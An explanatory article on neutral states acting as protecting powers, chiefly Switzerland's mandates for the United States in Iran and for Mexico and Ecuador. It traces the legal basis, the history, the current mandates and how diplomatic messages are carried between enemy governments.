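# Neutral states as protecting powers: how Switzerland and others carry messages between enemies

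## What a protecting power is

A protecting power is a state that represents another state's interests in a country where that state has no diplomatic mission. Two governments need one when they break off relations and close their embassies, because their citizens still live, travel and get arrested in each other's territory, and in a crisis the governments may have to reach each other within hours. Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 21 May 1980, a few weeks after President Jimmy Carter cut ties during the hostage crisis at the American embassy in Tehran. On 3 January 2020, after an American air strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, a Swiss diplomat in Tehran delivered a message from Washington to the Iranian government. Snopes' *Here's How Countries in Conflict, Like Iran and the US, Still Talk* (2020) quotes the Reuters report of that day, in which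 the Swiss foreign ministry confirmed the delivery but did not disclose the message's contents.

In this example the United States is the sending state, whose interests need looking after, and Iran is the host state (the "receiving State" in treaties), where the work happens. The mandate is the agreement under which Switzerland acts, including the tasks it covers. *Die Schweiz als Schutzmacht* (Wisard, Wylie and colleagues, 2006), a collection published by the Swiss foreign ministry, makes the consent of all three governments part of the definition. Each mandate covers only one state's interests in the other. Iran chose Pakistan, not Switzerland, to look after its interests in the United States. A country that represents both sides of a quarrel, as Switzerland agreed to do for Russia and Georgia after their 2008 war, holds two mandates.

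An interests section is the office that handles the sending state's business under the protecting power's flag. From the 1960s on, many host states let the sending state's own diplomats work in it, so a government could break relations as a public gesture and keep most of the practical benefits. The American section in Havana was an extreme case. It occupied the old United States embassy and was legally part of the Swiss embassy, but the Americans on its staff numbered in the hundreds and the Swiss in the teens, according to the political scientist Daniel Warner in *La diplomatie suisse en action pour protéger des intérêts étrangers* (Faillettaz, Warner and colleagues, 2014).

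### Courier, mediator, custodian

Swiss officials count acting as a protecting power among their country's "good offices", an umbrella term for a third state's help to parties in conflict. The Swiss foreign ministry, the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), applies the term to tasks as different as hosting conferences, representing foreign interests and mediating.

A courier carries messages without proposing terms. Swiss diplomats call this role "Briefträger", or postman. A mediator joins the discussion of the issues and proposes terms. A custodian holds sensitive information and releases it only on agreed conditions, as a notary might keep a sealed envelope that two business partners may open only together.

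Lawyers have long distinguished carrying messages between states from mediating between them. In the narrow sense of the Hague Convention of 1907, good offices meant bringing two states in dispute back to negotiations and then staying out of the talks. A survey of Swiss practice by the Swiss diplomat Raymond Probst (1989) groups these narrow good offices with mediation, conciliation and arbitration as the classical instruments of international law, and deals with the protecting power separately. The Swiss foreign ministry now uses "facilitation" when Switzerland brings the parties together without joining the dialogue and "mediation" when it helps look for the solution (FDFA, *Good offices*, 2021).

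In principle, a protecting power is a courier rather than a mediator. The historian Thomas Fischer explains in the collection by Wisard and colleagues that it never acts in its own name, but speaks for the state that engaged it or does what treaties and custom require. In several Cold War cases he describes, however, Swiss diplomats used the contacts they gained through a mandate to launch their own peace initiatives. Fischer criticizes this practice, arguing that it is likely to create a conflict of interest and that failed mediation can also damage the original mandate.

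Protecting powers have always provided a simple form of custody, though it gets less attention. During the Paris uprising of August 1944, René Naville, who ran the Swiss consulate, was in charge of German, Italian and Japanese interests in the city. Resistance fighters suspected that enemies were hiding in the German and Italian embassies and tried repeatedly to get in. Naville had put Swiss staff inside, and he turned the fighters away each time, though with difficulty, according to the historian Marc Perrenoud's account in Faillettaz and colleagues. Naville had to keep people out until the owners returned, but a full custodian must also let the right party in at the agreed time, which is much harder to promise.

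Each role needs a different kind of trust. Both sides must believe that a courier delivers messages unchanged and on time, but the courier's opinion of the messages hardly matters. A mediator must understand the messages and seem fair about them. A custodian knows something that one side badly wants to learn early, so it must also be able to withstand pressure.

### The first legal root: diplomatic law

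Two bodies of law deal with protecting powers, and they developed for different reasons. The more familiar one is the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. According to the United Nations' introductory note to the convention, eighty-one states took part in the conference that produced it, and it opened for signature on 18 April 1961.

Article 45 applies when two states break off relations or one of them recalls its mission. The host state must then "respect and protect the premises of the mission, together with its property and archives", even in an armed conflict. The sending state may entrust custody of the premises, and protection of its interests and nationals, to a third state "acceptable to the receiving State". Under Article 46, a state with no embassy in the host state may ask a state that has one to protect its interests temporarily, if the host agrees beforehand.

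The drafters were mostly writing down existing custom. In the volume by Wisard and colleagues, the historian Neville Wylie argues that they did so because protecting powers in the developing world often struggled to get the facilities and security they needed from new governments that felt no attachment to European diplomatic habits.

Neither article mentions carrying messages between governments. That work has to fall under the broad phrase about protecting a state's interests, and how far it goes depends on the mandate and on what the three governments will tolerate.

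### The second legal root: the law of war

The role's other root is humanitarian. In wartime, a protecting power also checks how a belligerent treats the enemy nationals it holds. The 1929 convention on prisoners of war first gave this task a firm legal basis. Its Article 86 allowed the protecting power's representatives to go "to any place, without exception, where prisoners of war are interned" and talk to the prisoners, as a general rule without witnesses. The Japanese and Balkan delegations objected to these rights, and Wylie reports that they passed by a single vote.

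The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 took over the system and widened it. All four contain the same provision on protecting powers, as Article 8 in the first three (on the wounded, the shipwrecked and prisoners of war) and Article 9 in the fourth (on civilians). According to the *Commentary on the Third Geneva Convention* of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), it "regulates the appointment, role and functioning" of these states. The provision's key sentence requires the parties to apply the Convention "with the cooperation and under the scrutiny of the Protecting Powers". The protecting powers' delegates need the approval of the state in which they work, may not exceed their mission, and must take account of that state's security needs. If nobody is doing this work, Article 10 of the prisoners' convention requires the detaining state to ask a neutral state or an impartial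 organisation to step in. If that fails, it must turn to a humanitarian body such as the ICRC or accept its offer of help.

Swiss diplomats call the two kinds the "Vienna mandate" and the "Geneva mandate". A state can hold both at once but rarely does. Wisard and colleagues count three times since 1945 that Switzerland exercised a Geneva mandate, and only the last, between India and Pakistan in 1971–72, achieved much.

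In 2006, Wylie counted only four wars after 1949 in which both sides had protecting powers: Suez in 1956, Goa in 1961, India and Pakistan in 1971, and the Falklands in 1982. He gives several reasons for this. The Soviet Union had fought Germany without any third party's help and distrusted anyone who offered to act as an impartial intermediary. In Korea, each side wanted to win over the prisoners it held to its own politics, and conscientious inspectors would have interfered. In the decades of civil wars that followed, governments were unlikely to accredit a foreign state to represent the rebels they were fighting. The ICRC could gain access to these conflicts, and it took over most of the humanitarian work.

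Governments tried to repair the system. The ICRC's *Draft Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of August 12, 1949* (1973) contained an Article 5 on appointing protecting powers and their substitute, and Additional Protocol I, which states adopted in 1977, kept the article under the same number. It obliges the parties to use the system from the beginning of a conflict. If they cannot agree on a protecting power, the ICRC may ask one side for at least five states it would trust with the task, ask its enemy for at least five it would admit, and approach any state on both lists. The procedure is sensible, but it still requires both enemies to be willing to write lists. Only one of Wylie's four cases, the Falklands, came after the protocol.

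### From 1870 to 1945, and the decline

Diplomats helped other countries' nationals long before the law provided for it. In the 16th century, French envoys in the Ottoman Empire defended fellow believers of any nationality. By the mid-19th century, European merchants in the Levant and Latin America routinely went to a friendly country's consul when they had none of their own. Wartime protection came later, after belligerents began expelling enemy consuls.

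The Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 was the turning point in the development of protecting powers. The German states chose several neutrals to act for them in France. Switzerland, in its first mandates, acted for Bavaria and Baden, the United States for the North German Confederation, Saxony and Hesse, and Russia for Württemberg. The American minister in Paris, Elihu Washburne, stayed through the siege, went between the two sides and tried to get German civilians out safely. Wylie notes that he exceeded his instructions in doing so, and that much of the institution grew out of individual diplomats doing the same. In the First World War, James Gerard, the American ambassador in Berlin, extended the work to prisoners of war. From early 1915, American reports on the prison camps became one of the main ways of holding Britain and Germany to their obligations. Switzerland held 36 mandates for 18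 states during that war.

The numbers for the Second World War are far larger, and sources differ slightly. Swissinfo's *Need a diplomatic messenger?* gives 219 mandates for 35 governments, and the FDFA also puts the peak at 219. A later article, Swissinfo (2025), gives more than 200 mandates for around 42 countries, based on Dodis, the research project that publishes Switzerland's diplomatic documents. The two country figures probably measure different things. Wisard and colleagues specify that Switzerland represented 35 states at once, at the peak, whereas 42 appears to be the total for the whole war. The count also depends on whether it includes mandates that Switzerland exercised in practice but without formal recognition. About 150 people in Bern and a thousand abroad worked on foreign interests.

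The system worked surprisingly well between Britain and Germany. Between January and November 1941, London sent the German Foreign Ministry 31 protests about the treatment of prisoners, and only five got an unsatisfactory reply. When the two countries began shackling each other's prisoners in reprisal in the autumn of 1942, the German general Alfred Jodl assumed that the protecting power would eventually step in and find a solution. Some diplomats interpreted their mandates very broadly for humanitarian ends. In Budapest, the Swiss vice-consul Carl Lutz, whose section represented Britain, the United States and twelve other states, played a decisive part in saving tens of thousands of Jews. In August 1945, Japan's offer to surrender reached Washington through Bern.

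Elsewhere the system barely existed. Germany refused to let the countries it had conquered or the Soviet Union appoint protecting powers. Most prisoners of the Second World War, in both Europe and the Far East, had no protecting power.

The number of Swiss mandates fell sharply after 1945, to four by 1948, but it has risen again whenever states have broken off relations. It went from 5 to 17 in 1956, the year of the Suez crisis, and reached 24 after the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. It then fell to ten by 1990 and four by 2006. Fischer attributes this later fall to the end of the Cold War, when many old enemies restored relations, and to the spread of civil wars, in which protecting powers are of no use. By 2021 the number had risen slightly, to seven.

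### Neutrality in law and neutrality as a policy

The Vienna Convention requires a protecting power to be a third state acceptable to the host. It does not have to be neutral, and many protecting powers have not been. In 1948, when Switzerland was down to four mandates, the United States held at least thirty, which its government saw as a useful way to spread its influence. Warner lists more recent examples: Turkey acted for the United States in Libya, Canada for Israel in Cuba, and Germany for Britain in Iran. Neutrality often helps make a state acceptable, but the law leaves the choice to the parties.

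In law, neutrality is a status with duties, most of them set out in the Hague Conventions of 1907. A neutral state keeps out of wars between other states, closes its territory to the belligerents' troops, and applies any restriction on arms exports to both sides alike. A permanently neutral state accepts these duties in advance for every future war, so it cannot join a military alliance. Switzerland has been permanently neutral since 1815, when the Congress of Vienna recognised its neutrality as perpetual.

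Neutrality as a policy is everything a state does beyond those duties to convince others that it will fulfil them. The Swiss needed such a policy from the start because they had failed to stay neutral in the Napoleonic wars. *Die Umdeutung der Neutralität*, a German-language history of the period, describes how they had to restore confidence in their neutrality after 1815, both among the neighbouring powers and at home, partly by improving their defences. Taking on mandates became part of this effort. In August 1939, when Germany asked whether Switzerland would represent it in the British Empire if war came, the senior Swiss diplomat Pierre Bonna wrote that the task was honourable, had its drawbacks, and would give Switzerland an additional guarantee in its dealings with the state it served. He added that some people called this sort of thing "active neutrality".

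A policy of neutrality leaves room for judgement, which can cause friction. Livia Leu, the Swiss ambassador in Tehran until 2013, said Switzerland could not avoid explicitly condemning the storming of British diplomatic compounds there in 2011, even though it was representing the United States to the Iranian government at the time. Whether a state counts as neutral also depends partly on other states. The commission that supervised the Korean armistice after 1953 had four members, with Sweden and Switzerland treated as the West's neutrals and Poland and Czechoslovakia as the East's. The Swiss thought this was incompatible with their idea of neutrality and at one point considered giving the mandate back.

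## How a mandate is agreed and what it covers

A Swiss mandate usually begins when two states break off relations and one or both ask Switzerland to act for them. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, decides whether to accept. Switzerland then signs an agreement with the state it will represent, and the host state consents. The order of the last steps can vary, and Switzerland sometimes offers to act before it is asked, but no mandate takes effect until all three governments have agreed.

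Switzerland signs an agreement with the sending state and gets the host's consent separately, so the two hostile governments never have to negotiate with each other. But this means Switzerland can sign and announce an agreement that has no effect until the host consents.

The American mandate in Iran took only about six weeks to arrange. After the two countries' diplomatic relations ended in April 1980, the United States asked the Swiss Federal Council to take over its interests in Iran. The Swiss accepted in May and Iran confirmed its approval, according to a 2014 article in Swiss Review, the magazine for Swiss citizens abroad.

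### Mexico and Ecuador in 2024

The most recent pair of mandates came about after Ecuadorian police forced their way into the Mexican embassy in Quito on 5 April 2024 and seized Jorge Glas, a former vice-president of Ecuador. Glas had two convictions for corruption and was facing new charges. He had been living in the embassy since December, and Mexico had granted him asylum shortly before the raid, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to represent Mexico’s diplomatic interests in Ecuador*. Mexico broke off relations with Ecuador on the day of the raid.

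Mexico and Ecuador both asked Switzerland to act as protecting power. The FDFA's *Switzerland takes on protecting power mandate for Mexico and Ecuador* (2024) reports that the Federal Council approved the two agreements on 7 June, nine weeks after the break in relations. Switzerland signed with Mexico on 15 June at the Bürgenstock resort, where it was hosting a summit on Ukraine, and with Ecuador in Bern on 24 June, eighty days after the raid.

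The three governments handled publicity very differently in the nine days between the signatures. Mexico's foreign minister, Alicia Bárcena, posted photographs of the ceremony and announced that Switzerland would "protect, represent and exercise our diplomatic and consular functions" in Ecuador. Under media pressure, Ecuador announced on 16 June that it had a "mirror agreement" of its own, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland lands in middle of dispute between Mexico and Ecuador*. The Swiss ministry refused to discuss the details and published its press release only on the day Ecuador signed.

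The mirror arrangement probably made consent easier. Mexico and Ecuador were each the sending state under one agreement and the host state under the other. Each needed the other's permission for its own mandate, so each had a good reason to grant permission in return.

Switzerland did not discuss the terms, so most of what is publicly known about its tasks comes from Ecuador and Mexico. Ecuador said that Switzerland would be its "diplomatic channel" to Mexico and would support its consular services. For Mexico, the Swiss also look after diplomatic property in Ecuador, as the Ecuadorian news site Primicias reported in *Suiza ayuda a México en el resguardo de las propiedades diplomáticas*. Looking after property is routine in most mandates, but in this case Ecuador had just broken into the Mexican embassy.

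Neither government treated the arrangement as a step towards reconciling. Mexico made clear that it was not opening talks on restoring relations, and each country had already sued the other at the International Court of Justice. Some observers in the region objected to the choice of a European state. Pedro Brieger, who runs an online newspaper on Latin America, told Swissinfo it was "ridiculous" that two Latin American countries should resort to European mediation, and blamed governments that had let the region's organisations collapse. His complaint about those organisations may be fair, but Switzerland had agreed only to maintain minimal contact between the two countries during the dispute, not to mediate.

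Both mandates were still needed more than two years after the raid. In June 2026 Ecuador's president, Daniel Noboa, said he would like to restore relations (El Heraldo, *Gobierno volvería retomar las relaciones diplomáticas con México*, 2026). Three weeks later Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said Ecuador would first have to make amends, including over Glas's legal situation (Urrutia and Muñoz, *Se requiere desagravio por parte de Ecuador para restablecer relaciones diplomáticas*, 2026).

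### Who does the consular work

Mandates differ most in how much everyday consular work the protecting power does itself. A mandate can include all or none of this work, which covers passports, birth certificates and prison visits and takes far more staff time than carrying messages between governments.

In Iran, the Swiss mandate covers both consular and political work. The Foreign Interests Section of the Swiss embassy in Tehran takes passport applications from American citizens, records changes in their civil status and tries to help those in trouble. In 2014 it had a team of ten, in offices separate from the embassy, and looked after about 10,000 registered Americans and dual nationals. Swiss Review compares its consular duties to those of the chancery at any Swiss embassy. On the political side, Swissinfo's March 2026 article *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting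 adversaries is changing* lists high-level messages and help with prisoner exchanges among the tasks Switzerland has carried out.

Russia and Georgia chose a lighter arrangement, as did Mexico and Ecuador. Each country's own staff handle administrative and consular business in the other's territory, in an interests section under Swiss protection. This costs Switzerland little. A protecting power is entitled to recover its expenses from the sending state, but Switzerland has sometimes not charged when the sending state provides the staff. Swiss Review cites the mandates between Georgia and Russia and between the United States and Cuba as examples.

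The lighter arrangement requires more of the host state, which has to accept an office run by a government it has fallen out with. It also works only if the sending state provides staff. Ecuador's mandate in Venezuela, dating from December 2024, is of this type on paper. Yet after an earthquake in Venezuela in 2026, Ecuador had to send consular officials to Caracas to help its citizens. They began work on 3 July in the Ecuadorian interests section inside the Swiss embassy, according to El Telégrafo's *Ecuador reactiva la atención consular para sus ciudadanos en Venezuela* (2026). At first they offered only advice, registration and emergency help. A week later they were due to start issuing passports and registering births, marriages and deaths. The team was to stay for an initial 30 days. The word "reactivating" in the headline suggests that Ecuadorians in Venezuela had been getting little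 or no such help before.

Switzerland's mandate to represent Iran in Canada includes no consular work. Canada broke off relations and closed its embassy in Tehran in 2012, but Iran and Switzerland did not sign their agreement until June 2019, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland to represent Iranian interests in Canada* reported. The mandate makes little practical difference to Iranians living in Canada, but it gives the Iranian government a recognised representative there and a way to get messages through.

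### The Swiss mandates in late 2026

The FDFA last updated its official list of mandates on 20 December 2024, the day after it added Ecuador in Venezuela. Seven of the eight mandates listed are active. The eighth, Iran in Egypt, is "currently inactive", according to the FDFA's *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Iran*. The ministry does not explain why, but Iran and Egypt have long had their own diplomats in each other's capitals and probably no longer need a go-between.

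| Sending state | Host state | Since | Who does the consular work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Egypt | 1979 | Switzerland, when active | Inactive |
| United States | Iran | 1980 | Switzerland | In force |
| Russia | Georgia | 2009 | Russian staff | On the official list of December 2024 |
| Georgia | Russia | 2009 | Georgian staff | On the official list of December 2024 |
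| Iran | Canada | 2019 | Not covered | In force |
| Mexico | Ecuador | June 2024 | Mexican staff | Relations still broken in July 2026 |
| Ecuador | Mexico | June 2024 | Ecuadorian staff | Relations still broken in July 2026 |
| Ecuador | Venezuela | December 2024 | Ecuadorian staff | In use in July 2026; Ecuador is considering reopening its embassy |
| Saudi Arabia | Iran | 2018 | – | Ended in 2023 |
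| Iran | Saudi Arabia | 2018 | – | Ended in 2023 |
| United States | Venezuela | Signed in 2019 | – | Never took effect |

Some older lists date the Russian and Georgian mandates to 2008. Georgia broke off relations with Russia after the war that August, and the two countries agreed on Switzerland around the new year, after long negotiations.

A protecting power's work ends when the two countries resume relations, whether or not it helped reconcile them. Switzerland had seven mandates in 2022 and lost two in 2023, when Iran and Saudi Arabia restored relations. It had represented each country in the other for about five years, but it had no part in the talks that ended the break. China brokered the agreement, with help from Oman and Iraq. By June 2024 Switzerland had seven mandates again, though the list had changed.

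Ecuador's mandate in Venezuela may be the next to end. On 23 September 2026 the Ecuadorian foreign minister, Roberto Kury, said his government was considering whether to reopen its embassy in Caracas but had not yet reached an official position (Romero Páez, 2026, *¿Ecuador evalúa reabrir su embajada en Venezuela?*).

### Each side chooses its own protecting power

Mexico and Ecuador both chose Switzerland, but enemies often pick different states. Algeria first represented Iran's interests in the United States, and Pakistan took over in 1992. Pakistan also mediated between the two countries in 2026. The United States and Iran therefore each have a representative of their own choosing in the other's capital, and each had to accept the other's choice only as the host country.

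Cuba and the United States did the same in 1961. The United States asked Switzerland to represent it in Havana, and Cuba, which was aligning itself with the Soviet Union, chose communist Czechoslovakia to act for it in Washington. In 1977 the two governments agreed to open interests sections staffed by their own people, and after that the Swiss mandate in Havana was largely a formality. The Czechoslovak mandate lasted until April 1991, when Switzerland took it over at Cuba's request. The communist government in Prague had fallen by then, and Cuba presumably no longer saw Czechoslovakia as a friend. Switzerland then represented both sides until they restored relations in 2015.

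The United States also relies on states other than Switzerland, and three of these arrangements began without a formal break in relations. The United States has never had diplomatic relations with North Korea, where Sweden has looked after its interests since 1995. Sweden's diplomats left Pyongyang during the Covid-19 pandemic and did not return until September 2024, so for about four years nobody was there to do the work in person. The United States closed its embassy in Syria in 2012 because of the civil war, without formally ending relations, and the Czech Republic took on American interests there that year. American diplomats left Kabul when the Taliban took power in 2021, and that November Qatar agreed to host an American interests section in its embassy there.

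The Czech mandate is the most likely of the three to lapse, and may already have lapsed. American envoys began dealing directly with the new Syrian government after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

None of the three is permanently neutral. Sweden joined NATO in 2024, the Czech Republic has been a member since 1999, and Qatar hosts the largest American military base in the Middle East.

### Venezuela, where the host never agreed

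The process can fail at the last step, the host state's consent, as it did in Venezuela. In January 2019 the United States recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as president, and the government of Nicolás Maduro broke off relations. Later that year Switzerland and the United States signed an agreement for the Swiss to represent American interests in Caracas. The Swiss were to do mainly consular work, but also to help ease tensions between the United States and Venezuela.

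Venezuela never approved the agreement for Switzerland to represent American interests there. Swissinfo reported in 2022 that the agreement was still not in force after three years, and the Swiss foreign ministry confirmed that it was waiting for Caracas. American diplomats covered Venezuela from the embassy in Colombia instead. A week before the Swissinfo report, Russia had turned down a Swiss offer to act between it and Ukraine. In both cases, Switzerland could go no further without the host state's consent.

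The dispute over who was president seems to be only part of the explanation. Maduro's government had little reason to do a favour for a state that denied it was a government at all. But Ecuador also recognised an opposition leader, Edmundo González, as Venezuela's president in 2024, and relations broke down after that year's disputed election. Switzerland still took on Ecuador's mandate in Caracas that December. The Swiss government's *Switzerland takes on protecting power mandate for Ecuador in Venezuela* (2024) records that only Switzerland and Ecuador's ambassador in Bern signed the agreement, so Venezuela did not get a mandate of its own in return. The difference may be that the United States was trying to bring Maduro down through sanctions, which Ecuador was in no position to do.

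In early 2026, American forces captured Maduro and took him to a jail in New York. In March, the United States and Venezuela's interim government agreed to restore diplomatic and consular relations (Hairsine 2026, *US, Venezuela to restore diplomatic ties*). This removed the need for the American agreement, which had been signed almost seven years earlier and had never come into force.

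## How a message travels between Washington and Tehran

The Swiss channel began in November 1979, several months before the mandate it now belongs to. The United States and Iran still had diplomatic relations, but the American diplomats who would normally have carried messages in Tehran were hostages.

### Erik Lang's informal channel

Iranian students stormed the American embassy on 4 November 1979 and demanded that the United States hand over the deposed Shah. Iranians took 66 Americans captive that day, three of them at the Iranian foreign ministry. When the foreign ambassadors in Tehran met a few days later, the Swiss ambassador, Erik Lang, called for a sharp condemnation. Widmer (2020), in *Wie die Schweiz zu Donald Trumps Briefträgerin wurde*, quotes Lang, by then 89, as recalling that some colleagues thought he had gone too far. The Americans were impressed and asked Raymond Probst,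 the Swiss ambassador in Washington, whether Switzerland would help informally. The Swiss agreed at once.

Thomas Fischer reconstructed these months in a 2004 study for the Center for Security Studies in Zurich, which he summarises in the collection by Wisard and colleagues. He writes that the United States chose Switzerland because it knew from the Cuban mandate how the Swiss worked in a hostile capital, and because Iran's revolutionary government had just given Switzerland mandates in Egypt and South Africa. The legal basis was weak, however, because there could be no mandate while the United States and Iran still had diplomatic relations, and the Swiss could appeal only to humanitarian law.

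Lang in Tehran, the diplomat Edouard Brunner in Bern and Probst in Washington passed messages to one another. The Americans soon valued the three men's information as much as their deliveries. Lang regularly visited the American chargé d'affaires, one of the three captives at the foreign ministry, and took the hostages letters and parcels from their relatives. Lang also lived next door to Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, who became foreign minister that November and president early in 1980. *Switzerland's good offices in light of the American hostage-taking in Iran (1979-1981)* (Khasanov, 2023), which draws on Swiss and American archives, found that the State Department also treated Probst as an adviser.

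Some Swiss offers failed. When Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the leader of the revolution, announced that 13 women and Black hostages would go free, Switzerland offered a Swissair plane to fetch them. Iran refused because it feared that the United States would use the flight to smuggle in soldiers. The fear was reasonable, because the United States secretly sent soldiers into Iran the following April to try to rescue the remaining hostages.

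### The meetings at the Hotel Bellevue

In January 1980 the State Department listed people who might negotiate with Tehran on its behalf, including Lang. According to Khasanov, the department decided against him because negotiating might damage his usefulness as a humanitarian channel to the hostages. It instead chose Christian Bourguet and Héctor Villalón, two lawyers with friends among the moderates in the Iranian government, and used the Swiss line to check what they were doing and to send its own messages.

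The negotiators needed a discreet place to meet, and the Swiss foreign ministry was known for keeping secrets. Fischer quotes an American diplomat who thought the Swiss would probably execute an employee who leaked. Swiss officials met the Americans at Zurich airport, took them through customs and checked them in under false names at the Hotel Bellevue, 200 metres from the Swiss parliament. The negotiators met on 9–10 February and again on 12–14 March. Switzerland organised the talks at Washington's request but did not sit in on them. Fischer counts this as good offices in the classical sense and as clearly beyond a protecting power's duties.

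According to Widmer, the two sides worked out a plan in which an international commission would first investigate Iran's grievances, then relations would return to normal, and finally the hostages would go home. Khomeini ended the plan by refusing to let the government take the hostages from the students and leaving the hostages' fate to a parliament that Iranians were still electing. The Swiss had excellent contacts with Bani-Sadr and with Sadegh Ghotbzadeh, who had succeeded him as foreign minister, but neither man could get the hostages released. Lang had once obtained an audience with Khomeini in Qom, but Khomeini answered every question about the hostages by telling him to read the Koran.

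On a visit to Washington, Brunner himself advised the State Department to look for another channel, one with real access to Khomeini's circle. The advice was good, and unusually candid about the limits of his own service.

### Two dates for one mandate

President Carter broke off relations with Iran on 7 April 1980. Two days later the Swiss foreign ministry said that the United States had asked Switzerland to represent it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Swiss asked to represent US interests in Iran* (1980). Sources disagree about when the mandate began. The ministry's own list of past mandates, printed in the collection by Wisard and colleagues, gives 24 April, while its current page about Iran gives 21 May.

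The ministry does not explain the difference. Most likely Switzerland took up the work before all three governments had completed the formalities. The older list records the "takeover" and "handing back" of each mandate, so 24 April would be the day the Swiss formally took over this one. The later date fits Swiss Review's account that Switzerland accepted in May. There had been doubts in Bern beforehand. Lang was wary of the mandate because he expected Khomeini to decide personally whether to allow it, while Probst thought Switzerland had a duty to accept.

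Khasanov writes that Washington made its official request only after the rescue mission of 24 April. This is hard to reconcile with the Swiss announcement two weeks earlier, unless Washington had already made a preliminary request. Fischer dates the start of the mandate to 16 April, but he also gives that as the day of the rescue mission, so the date is probably a mistake.

The mandate's start date hardly affected the messages. In mid-April, after relations had been broken off but before the mandate took effect, the State Department was still writing to Bani-Sadr through Lang.

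### The failed rescue and the 52 signatures

The rescue mission ended in the Iranian desert on the night of 24 April, when an American helicopter hit a transport plane and eight servicemen died. Bani-Sadr summoned Lang immediately. Lang swore that neither he nor anyone else in Switzerland had known about the operation, and he told Widmer that Bani-Sadr believed him.

Washington had in effect protected the Swiss by not telling them about the raid. If Lang had known, he would have had to lie to the president of Iran or admit that his country had helped conceal it, and either could have ended the channel. Mavris reports in *‘Crown jewel’ or diplomatic relic?* that Swiss consular officials said they had no warning of the American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026 either.

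Lang next had to get the bodies home. Ayatollah Sadegh Khalkhali, a revolutionary judge, had displayed them to journalists in the occupied embassy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Hostage Crisis Chronology of Daily Events*. Bani-Sadr reportedly did not want to hand them directly to the American government. Lang negotiated with the help of Hilarion Capucci, an archbishop whom Iran's clerics respected for his support of the Palestinians, and in early May the coffins left for Zurich.

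The hostages remained captive for another eight months. In September 1980 Khomeini let Washington know through a secret German channel that he was willing to settle, and the Iranian parliament then chose Algeria, already Iran's protecting power in Washington, as mediator. Fischer explains that Algeria's revolutionary past and ideological closeness gave it the trust of the clerics around Khomeini, who never considered Switzerland for the role because it was a Western state. Daniel Warner gives the Swiss more credit in *Remembering Switzerland’s role in the American hostage crisis in Iran*, an opinion piece about a documentary film, where he writes that Lang and his colleagues negotiated the deal "with the help of Algeria". Fischer's archival work suggests instead that after April 1980 the Swiss kept to their duties as protecting power, while the Algerians shuttled between the capitals until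 they had an agreement.

The Swiss also had to confirm that all the hostages were on the plane, because the Americans feared that Iran would hold some back. On 20 January 1981, Lang boarded the waiting aircraft in Tehran, which took off only after he had collected the signatures of all 52 remaining hostages. The Americans needed someone whom Iran would allow on board and whose count they would believe.

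### From Washington to Bern

The Swiss foreign ministry discloses almost nothing about how it carries messages today. It "does not comment on activities related to its protecting power mandates", a spokesperson, Pierre-Alain Eltschinger, told Swissinfo. The two main sources are the American diplomatic record of 1980, which is now public, and a single newspaper report. *Swiss Back Channel Helped Defuse U.S.-Iran Crisis* (Hinshaw, Parkinson and Faucon, 2020), published in the Wall Street Journal in January 2020, describes the modern equipment. It relies on American officials and on serving and former Swiss diplomats, most of them unnamed. Markus Leitner, the Swiss ambassador in Tehran at the time, declined to comment for the report. Later descriptions of the equipment mostly repeat this one, so they do not independently confirm it.

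The sending government first writes the text of the message. A good example is the one Washington sent Iran after the rescue mission failed, which takes up four short paragraphs of the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Switzerland* (1980). The Americans admitted to the operation and said its sole purpose had been to free the hostages. They added that everyone involved had left Iran and that the United States still held the Iranian government responsible for the hostages' safety. David Newsom, an under secretary of state, drafted the telegram, and Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary, approved it. They classified it as secret, gave it the highest priority, "Flash", and labeled it "Nodis", which meant that nobody was to distribute it beyond its addressees.

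The telegram went first to the American ambassador in Bern, who was to give the message to Ruegg, an official at the Swiss foreign ministry. The ministry would send it to Lang, who would deliver it to Bani-Sadr and Ghotbzadeh. At least five people, two of them Swiss, therefore handled the text before any Iranian saw it, not counting code clerks.

Messages could also enter the channel in Washington. The U.S. State Department's *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Ambassador to Iran* (1980), the one from mid-April, went through the Swiss embassy. It is longer and closer to ordinary diplomatic correspondence. Its five numbered points include a complaint, an announcement of new sanctions, a request for suggestions and a question about when the new parliament could deal with the hostages. The last point is a hope for relations "based on equality and mutual respect".

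In both cases the Swiss received a text they could read. They probably still do. *US government uses Swiss diplomatic network to communicate with Iran* (2020), a post on Electrospaces, a blog about government communications, explains that two governments exchanging encrypted messages directly have to use the same encryption system, and governments dislike sharing theirs. They can avoid this by using a third country's network. But Swiss encryption, however strong, then protects the message only from outsiders, because Swiss officials have to be able to read it at either end.

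Bern is the centre of this network, which links the foreign ministry with the Swiss embassies in Washington and Tehran. Hinshaw and colleagues report that only the most senior officials have the key cards needed to use the equipment. They do not say how many people that is, or whether an official in Bern reads each message before it goes on, keeps a copy, or can send it back with a query. No public source confirms that the ministry sees the messages before its ambassador hands them over, though a ministry that takes its neutrality seriously would presumably want to.

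The usual risk at this stage is delay. In April 1980 the State Department was so worried about it that it asked the Swiss to telephone the message to Lang if they had no open circuit to him. An eavesdropper could have heard the message on an ordinary telephone line, but the Americans evidently thought speed was worth that risk. A connection can also fail completely. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the foreign ministry in Bern lost contact with its embassy in Havana for two days, when Washington might have wanted to use it.

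### The sealed room, the delivery and the reply

In Tehran, the message comes out of an encrypted fax machine in a sealed room of the Swiss embassy. The embassy was still using a fax in 2020. According to Electrospaces, government agencies are conservative about such equipment, partly because they must test anything new rigorously before trusting it with classified material. A fax also gives the ambassador a paper copy to carry.

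The ambassador takes the message to the Iranian foreign ministry in person. Early on the morning of 3 January 2020, within hours of the strike that killed Soleimani, Leitner delivered the American message to the foreign minister, Javad Zarif. It is not public whether he left the paper, read it aloud or did both, or who else was in the room. After delivery, the Swiss cannot control who in Tehran sees the message or how faithfully the foreign ministry reports it to the people who make the decision.

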